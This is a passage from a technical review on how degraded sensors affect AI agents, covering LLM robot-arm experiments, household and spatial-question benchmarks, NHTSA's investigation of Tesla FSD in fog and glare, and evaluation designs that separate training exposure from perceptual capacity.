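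How much a sensor matters depends on the model using it. Haiku 5.5's results alone might suggest that these tasks require depth readings and calibration, whereas Opus 5.5's alone might suggest that these are only a convenience. Pratt and colleagues found the opposite pattern in simulated predators, where the best planners lost the most when their sight was short. This is probably because a predator could not calculate the position of prey beyond its range of sight, while a capable model can calculate depth from colour images. Greater ability makes up for a poor sensor only if the agent can recover the missing information another way.

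### What the models learned beforehand

The comparison does not explain why Opus 5.5 compensates better than Haiku 5.5. The models differ in both training and reasoning, and their training data are undisclosed. Bagherieh and colleagues gave them no demonstrations or practice on RoboLab, but the models may have encountered something similar before. Camera calibration from matched features is a standard technique with decades of published explanations and code. Opus 5.5 probably learned it in training and may also have seen many images of robot arms.

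Training exposure is harder to define for general-purpose models. A VLA trained on blurred images has had direct exposure to the degraded input. A general-purpose model may never have controlled an arm without a depth sensor, but its training may still have included a textbook remedy for the problem. Applying that remedy to an unfamiliar robot also takes reasoning, and these results reflect both the training and the reasoning.

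With full input, a higher reasoning setting raised Opus 5.5's success by 14.6 points and Sonnet 5.5's by 17.2 with no change in either model's training, so reasoning has an effect of its own. Varying the reasoning setting at every level of sensory input would show how much of the compensation for reduced input depends on reasoning during the task.

Another approach is to invent a task that the models cannot have seen. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic note that classic control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, are common in training data. They therefore added TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game in which the model must keep a ball in the air. On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, newer Claude models generally did no better than older ones on their first attempts but improved more over later attempts. This suggests that they were better at adapting,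 not just at recalling a known solution. An invented sensor fault could serve the same purpose, although TwinFlipper itself does not involve a faulty sensor. Even then, a model might recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form.

### Practice with colour images only

Bagherieh and colleagues also let Opus 5.5 practise with limited sensors. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model's only sensor input was colour images, without depth or calibration, but it also received a written description of each scene and of the benchmark's scoring. Without practice, it succeeded in 26.4% of attempts.

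For each task, the model then had up to 48 practice attempts with the objects in different arrangements, and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could save notes and code in a folder for later attempts. After practice, it succeeded in 84.1% of attempts with new arrangements. The researchers repeated the practice five times per task and used the round that did best on a separate set of arrangements, so a single round would probably have helped somewhat less.

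The gain of 57.7 points reflects practice at the tasks as well as any benefit from getting used to poor sensors. In one Mahjong task, the model had to stand a tile at the end of a row. It learned that the tile had to be the right way up by comparing a success with a failure, and it also learned when to open the gripper. Its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Both lessons would have been just as useful with a depth camera.

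To isolate the effect of experience with limited sensors, a second copy of the model would have to practise the same tasks with depth and calibration, then be tested with colour images alone. The difference between the two copies' scores would be the exposure gap. Without that comparison, and without a score for the model on RoboDojo with full input, one cannot tell how much of the improvement came from experience with the limited sensors and how much from experience with the tasks.

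A variation of the experiment comes slightly closer to isolating the effect of learning to work with fewer sensors. The model attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve rose from 24% to 47%. It had not yet tried those twelve, so practice on them cannot explain the gain. The model had recorded ways to manage without depth and calibration, but it had also recorded the robot's physical limits and written reusable code for grasping, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

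The notes also helped weaker models. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice but 42.7% with the notes and code that Opus 5.5 had written. It received the same kind of images in both cases, so much of its difficulty was in working out a suitable procedure. However, the notes may have included solutions to the tasks as well as ways to cope with the sensors.

### Replacing images with words

At the fifth level of input in the RoboLab experiment, a second copy of the model described the camera images in words, and the model controlling the arm received only the descriptions. Opus 5.5's success rate was 36.8%, compared with 75.8% on colour images alone. This is the appropriate comparison because neither condition included depth or calibration. Bagherieh and colleagues explain that descriptions leave out geometric detail, such as whether the gripper lines up with an object.

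Earlier, in *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had found that giving models raw camera images between programs lowered their success, while giving them descriptions from a separate vision model raised it. They suggested that this was because models rarely learn from programming and images of physical tasks together.

Newer models may be better at reading images, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both studies included Opus 4.5. The descriptions also played different roles. In the CaP-X experiments, they supplemented the object positions that programs could get from functions using a depth camera. In Apple's experiment, the model had no depth data or calibration alongside the descriptions. Descriptions may well help a model that already has precise positions but fail as a substitute for them.

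Berman and colleagues provide better evidence of a change between model generations. They replaced the images in a robot-arm test with descriptions by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The images must have contained useful information that the older models could not extract, so limited model ability caused at least part of their difficulty.

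The form of the information mattered too. Showing the models a depth map made little difference, but a cursor that reported the object and its distance at a chosen point helped every model and raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Apple's system lets programs read depth as numbers, which may be one reason its models used depth so effectively.

### Household tasks with black images

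A model can also do parts of a task without using its camera, by following the instruction. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 870 simulated household tasks. The model chooses actions such as going to an object, picking it up or closing it, and the same rule-based program carries them out for every model. The program returns images but never reports whether an action worked. Some instructions deliberately leave out exactly what needs doing, for example by asking the robot to clean whichever dishes are dirty.

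The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the ten models tested, and for two smaller open models.

| Model | Success with images | Success with captions | Success with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% | 14.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 8.2% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

Given black images, GPT-6 Astra carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% when it could see. The model can evidently work out much of the procedure from the instruction, but to complete a task it usually has to see which objects need attention and whether each action has worked. Scoring only individual actions would have greatly understated how much the camera matters.

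The retention score would be just as misleading here. Embodied-R1.5 kept 63% of its success with black images and GPT-6 Astra kept only 15%, mainly because real images had improved Embodied-R1.5's success so little. The captions are also a limited test of what words can convey, because GPT-6 Astra wrote them without being given the task and so had no basis for choosing the details that would matter.

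Wei and colleagues then tested whether better perception would help models that had normal images. Giving the models the true state of every visible object raised success by only 2.1 to 3.6 points, while reporting whether their last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4 points. People using the same images and controls succeeded in 95.4% of tasks, so the images contained enough information for nearly all of them. Even with the true state of every visible object, GPT-6 Astra would have remained more than 50 points behind people. Its main problems were choosing what to look for, detecting failed actions and stopping at the right time.

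### Questions about degraded images

Unlike these experiments, *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on blurred or noisy images, but with questions instead of a robot. It tested 25 models on 1,102 questions about indoor scenes, such as how many objects of a certain kind are visible or how far the camera moved between two pictures. The researchers built a three-dimensional reconstruction of each real room and used it to produce nine kinds of degradation, including blur, haze, darkness and water on the lens, without changing the correct answers.

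The degradations were severe. For example, the low-resolution images were reduced to 2% to 5% of the original scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models as supplied, scored 63.1 out of 100 with clean images and averaged 56.7 with degraded ones. People scored 80.4 and 59.5, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on nearly a million questions about other rooms. They trained a second copy the same way but with clean images only.

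| Who answered | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as supplied | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on clean images | 73.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with degraded images | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| People | 80.4 | 59.5 |

The model trained with degraded images scored 6.6 points higher than people on such images, but this is weak evidence that it learned to handle the degradation, because the copy trained only on clean images also outscored people. Of the 24 points that training added on degraded images, practice with the questions on clean images accounts for nearly 23. The people had no comparable training, and many of the questions asked for exact distances or sizes, which people found difficult even with clean images.

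Comparing the two trained copies splits the drop into the same two parts as in the robot experiments. Degrading the images lowered the clean-trained copy's score by 8.3 points, of which 1.3 are the exposure gap and 7.0 are the residual gap. Unfamiliarity with the degradation therefore explains little of this model's drop once it had learned the task.

Training on some kinds of degradation gave almost no protection against others. Zhou and colleagues trained copies of the model without one category of degradation, then tested them on that category. They report that these copies generalised well. The copies did score far above the original model, but their average advantage over training on clean images alone was only about 0.1 points across the nine degradations.

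The remaining gap of 7.0 points may reflect lost information, but the scores don't show how much the trained model relied on the images. Its score of 63.9 on the low-resolution images suggests that it may have learned the typical sizes of furniture and the usual distances in rooms. The original model scored 33.5 with no image. Zhou and colleagues don't report the trained model's score with no image, which would show how much it could guess.

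A score on such questions is also weak evidence of how well a robot would act. SpaceDG gives the model one or two fixed pictures, and the model cannot move the camera for a better view. When Opus 5.5, looking from above, judged cubes to be 2 centimetres tall, it could lower the camera and measure them again, whereas in SpaceDG its first estimate would have been final. On the other hand, SpaceDG gives credit for distance estimates that are roughly right, but a robot relying on such an estimate could miss the object it was trying to grip.

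## Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A car on a motorway can't pause to take another picture, as a robot arm can, so it has to act on whatever its cameras show. A US government investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides evidence of what happens when that view degrades in ordinary use. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road and other vehicles.

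### The investigation

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives the reasons for the evaluation and lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

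In March 2026, NHTSA closed this evaluation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened an engineering analysis with a second document of the same title and date. An engineering analysis is a required step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
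|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged fault | The system's controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The system does not detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software at that time to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day.

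NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers were due on August 12, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, which cover the individual crashes, false alarms and an internal Tesla document about radar. Some of the answers may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier response, so NHTSA published only *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

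Tesla did not immediately comment on the March upgrade, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether his statement is accurate. In a 2025 email to the company, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, pointed out that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

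### Knowing that the view is poor

The alleged fault is specifically in the software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time, not in how FSD drives in fog generally. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

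Detecting bad input is a separate ability from coping with it. RobustVLA learned to move a robot arm correctly despite noisy images, but it wasn't required to report the noise. Conversely, a car whose cameras can't see through fog can still slow down or hand control to its driver if it recognises the fog.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

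where *v* is its speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the rate of braking. Suppose that fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, the reaction time is 1.5 seconds and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 109 metres and crashes. At 20 metres per second, it needs 59 metres and just stops in time. The cameras and the fog are the same in both cases, but the cameras are good enough for driving safely only at the lower speed.

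The timing of the warning matters just as much. A useful warning has to come when the fog appears. If the system alerts the driver only when the stationary car appears, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second has two seconds before impact.

A system can detect a degraded view with a classifier trained on images labelled as clear or degraded. The classifier scores each new image, and the system issues an alert if the score passes a threshold. Tesla's detectors probably work similarly, since NHTSA asks for the thresholds and training data of two of them, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. RENet's detector for walking robots used reconstruction errors instead.

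A detector can itself perform poorly on conditions missing from its training, as PROOF's gate did on kinds of corruption it had not been trained on. NHTSA has asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla's training data contained, which is a useful question for this reason. A detector can also lack the information it needs. For example, dust that hides a car may look much like a pale, empty background.

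Lowering the threshold catches more bad views but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 stretches of road have dangerously poor visibility, and that a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system, and if the car brakes at each alarm, the false alarms may themselves be hazardous. NHTSA also investigated unexpected braking, in a probe covering 695,000 Teslas. The agency closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

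NHTSA has asked what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because detecting a problem is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

### What the software updates could change

Tesla told NHTSA that the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not establish whether the drivers in those three crashes would have had time to react, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

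The update is for detecting poor visibility, so it could prevent crashes without improving FSD's ability to see other vehicles through dust or glare. A fall in crashes after its release would therefore be weak evidence of whether the original failures came from unfamiliar conditions or missing sensor information.

Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the camera chip's light readings before ordinary image processing. If so, it could recover detail that the processing had destroyed, but not where the chip itself was saturated. It would help less with fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked which cars have this capability and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

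### Why the crashes don't identify a cause

The crash reports are good evidence that warnings came late or not at all, because investigators can compare the time of an alert with the time of the crash. They are much weaker evidence about why FSD failed to detect what was ahead, which could be due to its training, its network or a lack of information in the images.

Nine crashes also do not give a crash rate without the number of miles FSD drove in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. Tesla's answer alone will not show how many miles FSD drove safely in those conditions.

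Overall safety statistics have the same problem, since they combine clear days with foggy ones. Senator Markey's office (2026) criticized Tesla's statistics for other reasons in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA. Citing a Reuters investigation, it said Tesla based its claims that FSD is far safer than human driving on weak and misleading analysis.

Crash counts also depend on the human driver, because a crash usually requires both an error by FSD and a failure by the driver to correct it. Suppose FSD makes 1,000 dangerous errors in fog and drivers correct 99% of them, leaving 10 crashes. If a less noticeable alert reduced that share to 98%, crashes would double with no change in FSD's perception or training. Drivers' trust in the system could have the same effect. Topka warned that a feature that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy could encourage them to rely on the system too much.

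The reported crashes are also a selective sample. Successful warnings rarely lead to a crash report, so a collection of crashes will include many in which the warning failed. NHTSA learned of most of the nine from the media or from reports that manufacturers must file under its Standing General Order on crashes involving driving automation. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA also opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened.

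Outsiders have even less information, and redacted crash records can keep them from telling whether poor visibility contributed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stationary from its reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the same difficulty with redacted federal records.

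### The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Radar uses much longer wavelengths than visible light, so it works in glare and is much less affected by fog and dust. This seems a strong reason to include it. But in an exchange quoted by Electrek (2026), Musk argued that Tesla's vision is now so good that adding radar introduces more noise than useful information and makes the car less safe. He also said that radar with high enough resolution did not exist at the time. Electrek replies that such radar has been widely available for years.

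Musk's argument against radar fails as a claim about perceptual capacity, because the best possible policy could ignore the radar whenever it was unhelpful. The argument could still be true of a particular trained system, because a false reading can do more harm than no reading, as it did with π0.5's proprioception. In the navigation tests, depth sensors protected some agents from camera faults but also introduced new failures.

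Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras alone. The title is weak evidence, since it could refer to a single incident or to a proposal that Tesla's engineers later rejected. Electrek finds the title revealing but acknowledges that it doesn't know what the document contains. NHTSA has also requested the distances at which Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, which are more likely to clarify what the cameras can do.

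Comparing Tesla's crashes with those of vehicles that carry lidar and radar would not settle the dispute, because the fleets also differ in software, training data, the roads and weather they drive in, and often in whether a person is supervising. Even comparing Teslas from before and after 2021 would be difficult, because the company introduced its detection software at about the time it began dropping radar, and has changed FSD many times since.

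### Data that would help

A better test would compare two versions of the same driving software, trained on the same journeys, one with radar and one without. Switching off the radar in a system trained to use it would be unfair, because the system would not have learned to work without it. Engineers could run both versions on the same recordings of fog and glare and measure how far away each first detected a vehicle ahead. This would remove the human driver from the comparison, but it would not show how either version would drive.

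To test whether a system had too little training in poor visibility, engineers could add more such footage to its training data and keep the cameras and software design fixed. If the new version detected vehicles much earlier in recordings it had not been trained on, the cameras must have been supplying information that the old version had not learned to use.

Crash rates before and after an update would also help, if the comparison matched journeys by visibility. Researchers would have to measure visibility independently of the car's own detector, for example from weather stations and the angle of the sun. Otherwise, a more sensitive detector would classify more journeys as foggy, and the crash rate in "fog" could fall even if driving were no safer. Researchers would also need to know which cars received the update and when, information that NHTSA did not have in March 2026.

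Crashes may be too rare to compare their numbers before and after an update. If nine were expected in a given period and the update had no effect, the chance of six or fewer would still be about 21%. Driver interventions and the time between an alert and a hazard would provide far more data, but interventions also depend on how attentive the driver is.

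## Evaluation designs that separate exposure from capacity

A crash record comes from a system with one training history and one set of sensors. In an experiment, researchers can vary both, and in several designs they do so to find out why an agent's performance drops.

### The full grid of training and test conditions

In the most direct design, researchers train one group of agents with clean sensors and another with degraded ones, then test both groups in both conditions. This gives the three success rates used in the decomposition and a fourth, R(d,c), for agents trained on degraded input and tested on clean input.

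The fourth rate is a useful check. Suppose that agents trained on blurred images beat clean-trained agents by 20 points on blurred images, but also by 15 points on clean ones. Most of their advantage must then come from better training in general, not from exposure to blur. The interaction between training and sensor removes this general advantage:

interaction = [R(d,d) − R(c,d)] − [R(d,c) − R(c,c)]

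The first bracket is the exposure gap, and in this example the interaction is 20 − 15 = 5 points.

A large interaction can come partly from worse performance with clean sensors. In the lidar maze experiment by Wisniewski and colleagues, PPO agents trained with noise beat clean-trained ones by 18.8 points in the noisiest test but lost to them by 15 points in the clean maze. Nearly half of the 33.8-point interaction is therefore lost performance in the clean maze. Researchers should report all four success rates and include some clean input in the degraded training, so that clean sensors don't become the unfamiliar condition.

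The gap that remains after training can be attributed to a sensor limit only if the systems being compared were trained for equally long. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers trained on two kinds of distortion did better than classifiers trained on one. But the first group had trained for 200 passes through the data and the second for 100. A classifier trained for 200 passes on a single kind of noise also improved, so the second distortion may have contributed little.

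Equal effort also includes equal tuning. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reinforcement-learning methods on noisy control tasks, mostly with settings that earlier researchers had chosen for clean or mildly distracting images, so unsuitable settings may partly explain poor results in heavy noise.

Training should continue until performance levels off, because agents often need longer to learn from noisy input. A simple check is to double the training time and see whether the score rises. A plateau shows only that the agent has stopped improving under that training method.

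A negative exposure gap or a negative residual gap is a clear sign of inadequate training. TD3 had a negative exposure gap in the maze, and Ren and colleagues' humanoid had a negative residual gap.

### Removing information and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in image classifiers. It evaluates methods for finding the pixels that matter most to a network. The usual test was to delete those pixels and measure how far accuracy fell, but the network might fail only because the damaged images looked unlike those it was trained on. The researchers therefore deleted the pixels from the training images as well and trained a new network from scratch, a method they call "remove and retrain".

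In one of its experiments, the researchers removed pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network was right 76.7% of the time on intact images, but only 0.5% of the time when 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. New networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%, averaged over five training runs. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost (the exposure gap), leaving 13 (the residual gap).

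The share of pixels removed is a poor measure of the information removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted either scattered pixels or one solid rectangle from photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and retrained the network each time.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
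| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, so the pixels around a small hole largely reveal what it hides, but a rectangle can hide a whole object, such as a bird. RobustVLA's near-complete recovery from dead pixels therefore doesn't show how a robot arm would cope with a patch of mud covering the same area, unless the arm can move its camera to see around the patch.

Redundant information can also mislead researchers. If a robot has two cameras but needs only one, removing either may not affect its performance, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing inputs in increasing amounts and looking for a sudden drop in performance. With only two or three sensors, researchers can test every combination.

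The damage itself can also reveal information about the scene. If a mask always covers the gripper, a retrained agent can learn to locate the gripper from the mask's position. Mask positions should therefore be independent of the image content, unless the real fault also depends on that content.

Because this design retrains the network, it can't show which information the original network used. This limits studies of a particular network, but not studies of perceptual capacity.

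### Changes that lose no information

Another approach is to alter the input reversibly, so that no information is lost. For example, inverting an image's colours replaces each pixel value *v* with 255 − *v*, and a second inversion restores the original. Any drop in performance must therefore come from unfamiliarity or from the model.

*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) reports that networks trained on ordinary images did much worse on negatives, although people can often recognise objects in them easily. Accuracy on negatives was relatively good only when the training images were very diverse. According to *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the effect is consistent across network designs, and earlier researchers could raise accuracy on negatives only by lowering it on normal images.

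Unfamiliarity is only one possible cause of poor performance on inverted images. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) describes a simple network for recognising handwritten digits in which inverting the image also reverses the network's ranking of the possible answers. The network therefore gets a digit wrong when inverted if it gets the normal version right, so its accuracies on normal and inverted digits can't add up to more than 100%. If it recognises 90% of normal digits, it can recognise at most 10% of inverted ones, even if it is trained on both. To separate unfamiliarity from a limit of this sort, researchers have to train the network on inverted images too.

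Inverting an image's colours is a better test of unfamiliarity than shuffling its pixels, because inversion leaves every edge in place. Shuffling rearranges the pixels of every image in the same fixed order. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) points out that common image networks exploit the two-dimensional structure of pictures. Each unit in their early layers receives input from a small neighbourhood of pixels, where it can detect an edge or a corner, and shuffling scatters those pixels across the image. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) explains that this prevents the network from learning the structure, even though no information is lost. Poor performance on shuffled images may therefore come from an unsuitable network, and practice may not help much.

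The same weakness makes scrambled input useful for studying model ability. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a list of numbers describing a simulated body, together with 32 numbers of pure noise. The researchers then mixed the numbers:

x = A × z

where *z* is the original list, *x* is what the agent received, and A is a fixed matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying *x* by that inverse recovers the original list exactly, including every number that describes the body. The agents trained and were tested with the same mixing and the same level of noise, so unfamiliarity was not the cause of any failure either. All seven methods still did much worse as the noise grew, although two of them held up relatively well. The drop must have come from the networks and how they learned.

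A seemingly small change to a network can greatly affect performance. Elsewhere in the study, adding a standard normalisation layer raised one method's score on a difficult robot-finger task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

If reversible changes to an image, such as inverting its colours, make an agent perform much worse, unfamiliarity becomes a more plausible explanation for its other failures. But the size of that drop does not show how much of the drop from a real fault is due to unfamiliarity. An agent might lose 30 points with inverted colours and 30 with blur for entirely different reasons.

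### Testing on new kinds of corruption

An agent trained with one kind of image corruption may have learned to handle poor images in general, or only that kind of corruption. To find out which, researchers leave another kind out of training and test the agent on it.

Geirhos and colleagues separated exposure from capacity using classifiers that sorted photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on one distortion consistently outperformed people on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount and looks much the same to people.

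Training on many distortions at once didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of two kinds of noise left out, had only 11% to 14% accuracy on the omitted noise. A network trained on the omitted noise scored above 70%. Without that second score, we couldn't tell whether the noisy images contained enough information to identify the objects.

This study is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what networks can do, although researchers still use its images and human results, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026). Its design has also become harder to apply because modern vision networks learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression damage, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C*. A network may do well on a standard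 corruption test because it has seen similar images before. Many VLAs are built on these networks, so leaving blur out of a robot's demonstrations doesn't make blur new to the model.

Li and colleagues created six distortions unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. To check that the images still contained enough information, they fine-tuned a large network on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions.

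| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shifted, glitchy strips | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network had evidently failed to use much of the usable information. With stickers, at least 43 of the 75 points lost were recoverable. The remaining 32 may have been lost because objects were hidden or because the network was still imperfect, and Li and colleagues do not establish the performance limit.

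It is hard to show that a corruption is new to a model. Li and colleagues argue, among other things, that models find the new distortions harder than the old ones, but a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. A comparison of image features gives better evidence, since it places the new distortions further from a large web collection than the old ones. A corruption also stops being new once models train on it, and models trained since Li and colleagues published their images may have seen them.

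Luo and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that act, by changing the background behind a simulated robot. When the training background was a single still picture, every method performed poorly with new pictures. When it was a greyscale video, new videos made little difference to some methods, including a basic one with no special protection against distractions. Colour videos caused a much larger drop. The variety of disturbances an agent sees in training seems to matter as much as whether it sees any.

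Random background noise was the hardest condition even when agents had trained with it. The noise never covered the robot, so its body was as clear in the image as before. A low score on a fault that agents trained with therefore doesn't prove that the sensor lost important information.

### Ceilings from a bound or the best known policy

The grid depends on finding a good policy for the degraded sensor. Where possible, researchers should also compare the agent's score with the best score any policy has reached using the same sensor, and with an upper bound on what any policy could score with it. The sensor's perceptual capacity lies between that best score and the upper bound.

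Take the invented agent that succeeded in 90% of attempts with a clean camera and 40% with a blurred one. Suppose that another agent reaches 75% with the blurred camera, and that a calculation like Majumdar and colleagues' gives an upper bound of 85%. The loss of 50 points then has three parts:

- At least 35 points are recoverable, because someone has found a policy that scores 75%.
- At least 5 points are due to the blurred camera, because no policy can use it to score more than 85%.
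- The other 10 points are undecided.

A better policy or a tighter bound would reduce the undecided part. Nobody can yet compute a useful bound for photographic images, so usually only the recoverable part can be measured. Testing a stronger model can raise that measurement substantially, as testing Opus 5.5 did for Haiku 5.5.

The best known policy must have the same sensors and means of movement as the agent under test. If an expert program succeeds using the true map, the task is possible, but it may still be impossible with a blurred camera. Researchers who try many policies should choose the best one on one set of routes and test it again on another, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck.

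If people control the robot through the same camera, their scores can also serve as a minimum estimate of the performance its images allow. The limit may be higher, because Geirhos and colleagues' specialised networks beat people on distorted photographs, and so did the best models on several of the LAION-C distortions.

### Equal impairment with unequal experience

Researchers can also give the same impairment to two groups that differ in how long they have lived with it. Neugebauer, Castner and colleagues (2023) did this with tunnel vision in *Simulating Vision Impairment in Virtual Reality*. Eight participants had retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease that destroys peripheral vision, and most had been diagnosed decades earlier. Eight others had healthy or corrected sight.

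Each sighted person wore a headset that tracked their eyes and blacked out everything except a small area around the point they were looking at. This area was between about 8 and 25 degrees across, and its size and shape came from measurements of a patient of similar age. Both groups practised at home for 20 sessions of 30 minutes over four weeks. They followed moving targets, searched for marked symbols, and steered through a virtual corridor full of obstacles.

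The researchers found the two groups equivalent in search score, time to complete the corridor and number of collisions. They could not establish either equivalence or a difference in tracking moving targets. Both groups improved with practice at similar rates.

Neugebauer and colleagues based their conclusion of equivalence on a test of whether the difference was within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test would not have been enough, because a small study can miss a real difference.

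However, the equivalence test seems to have treated thousands of trials as independent, although they came from only 16 people. With eight people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is about half the standard deviation between individuals. Ruling out a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations would normally take many more participants. The groups performed similarly, but a modest benefit of experience is still possible.

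The patients' eye movements differed from those of the sighted group. While searching, the patients more often looked towards places outside their current view, which suggests a learned strategy. The sighted group relied more on turning their heads. The simulation may have caused this, because the blacked-out area followed eye movements with a delay of about 79 milliseconds and probably followed head movements faster. Some of the differences shrank over the four weeks.

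If years of experience gave little advantage, the narrow view may have limited performance in both groups. There are other explanations. The researchers taught everyone a systematic scanning pattern at the start, which may have given the sighted group a technique that patients otherwise take years to learn. Many of the patients also had blurred vision, which could have cancelled out any advantage from experience.

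Few virtual-reality studies of vision loss include both sighted people and people with impaired vision. *A Systematic Review of Extended Reality (XR)* (Kasowski, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) examined 227 studies of vision loss that used virtual reality and related technology. Only about 7% of the low-vision studies included both sighted people and people with low vision, and none of the studies of artificial vision from implants included both sighted and blind people.

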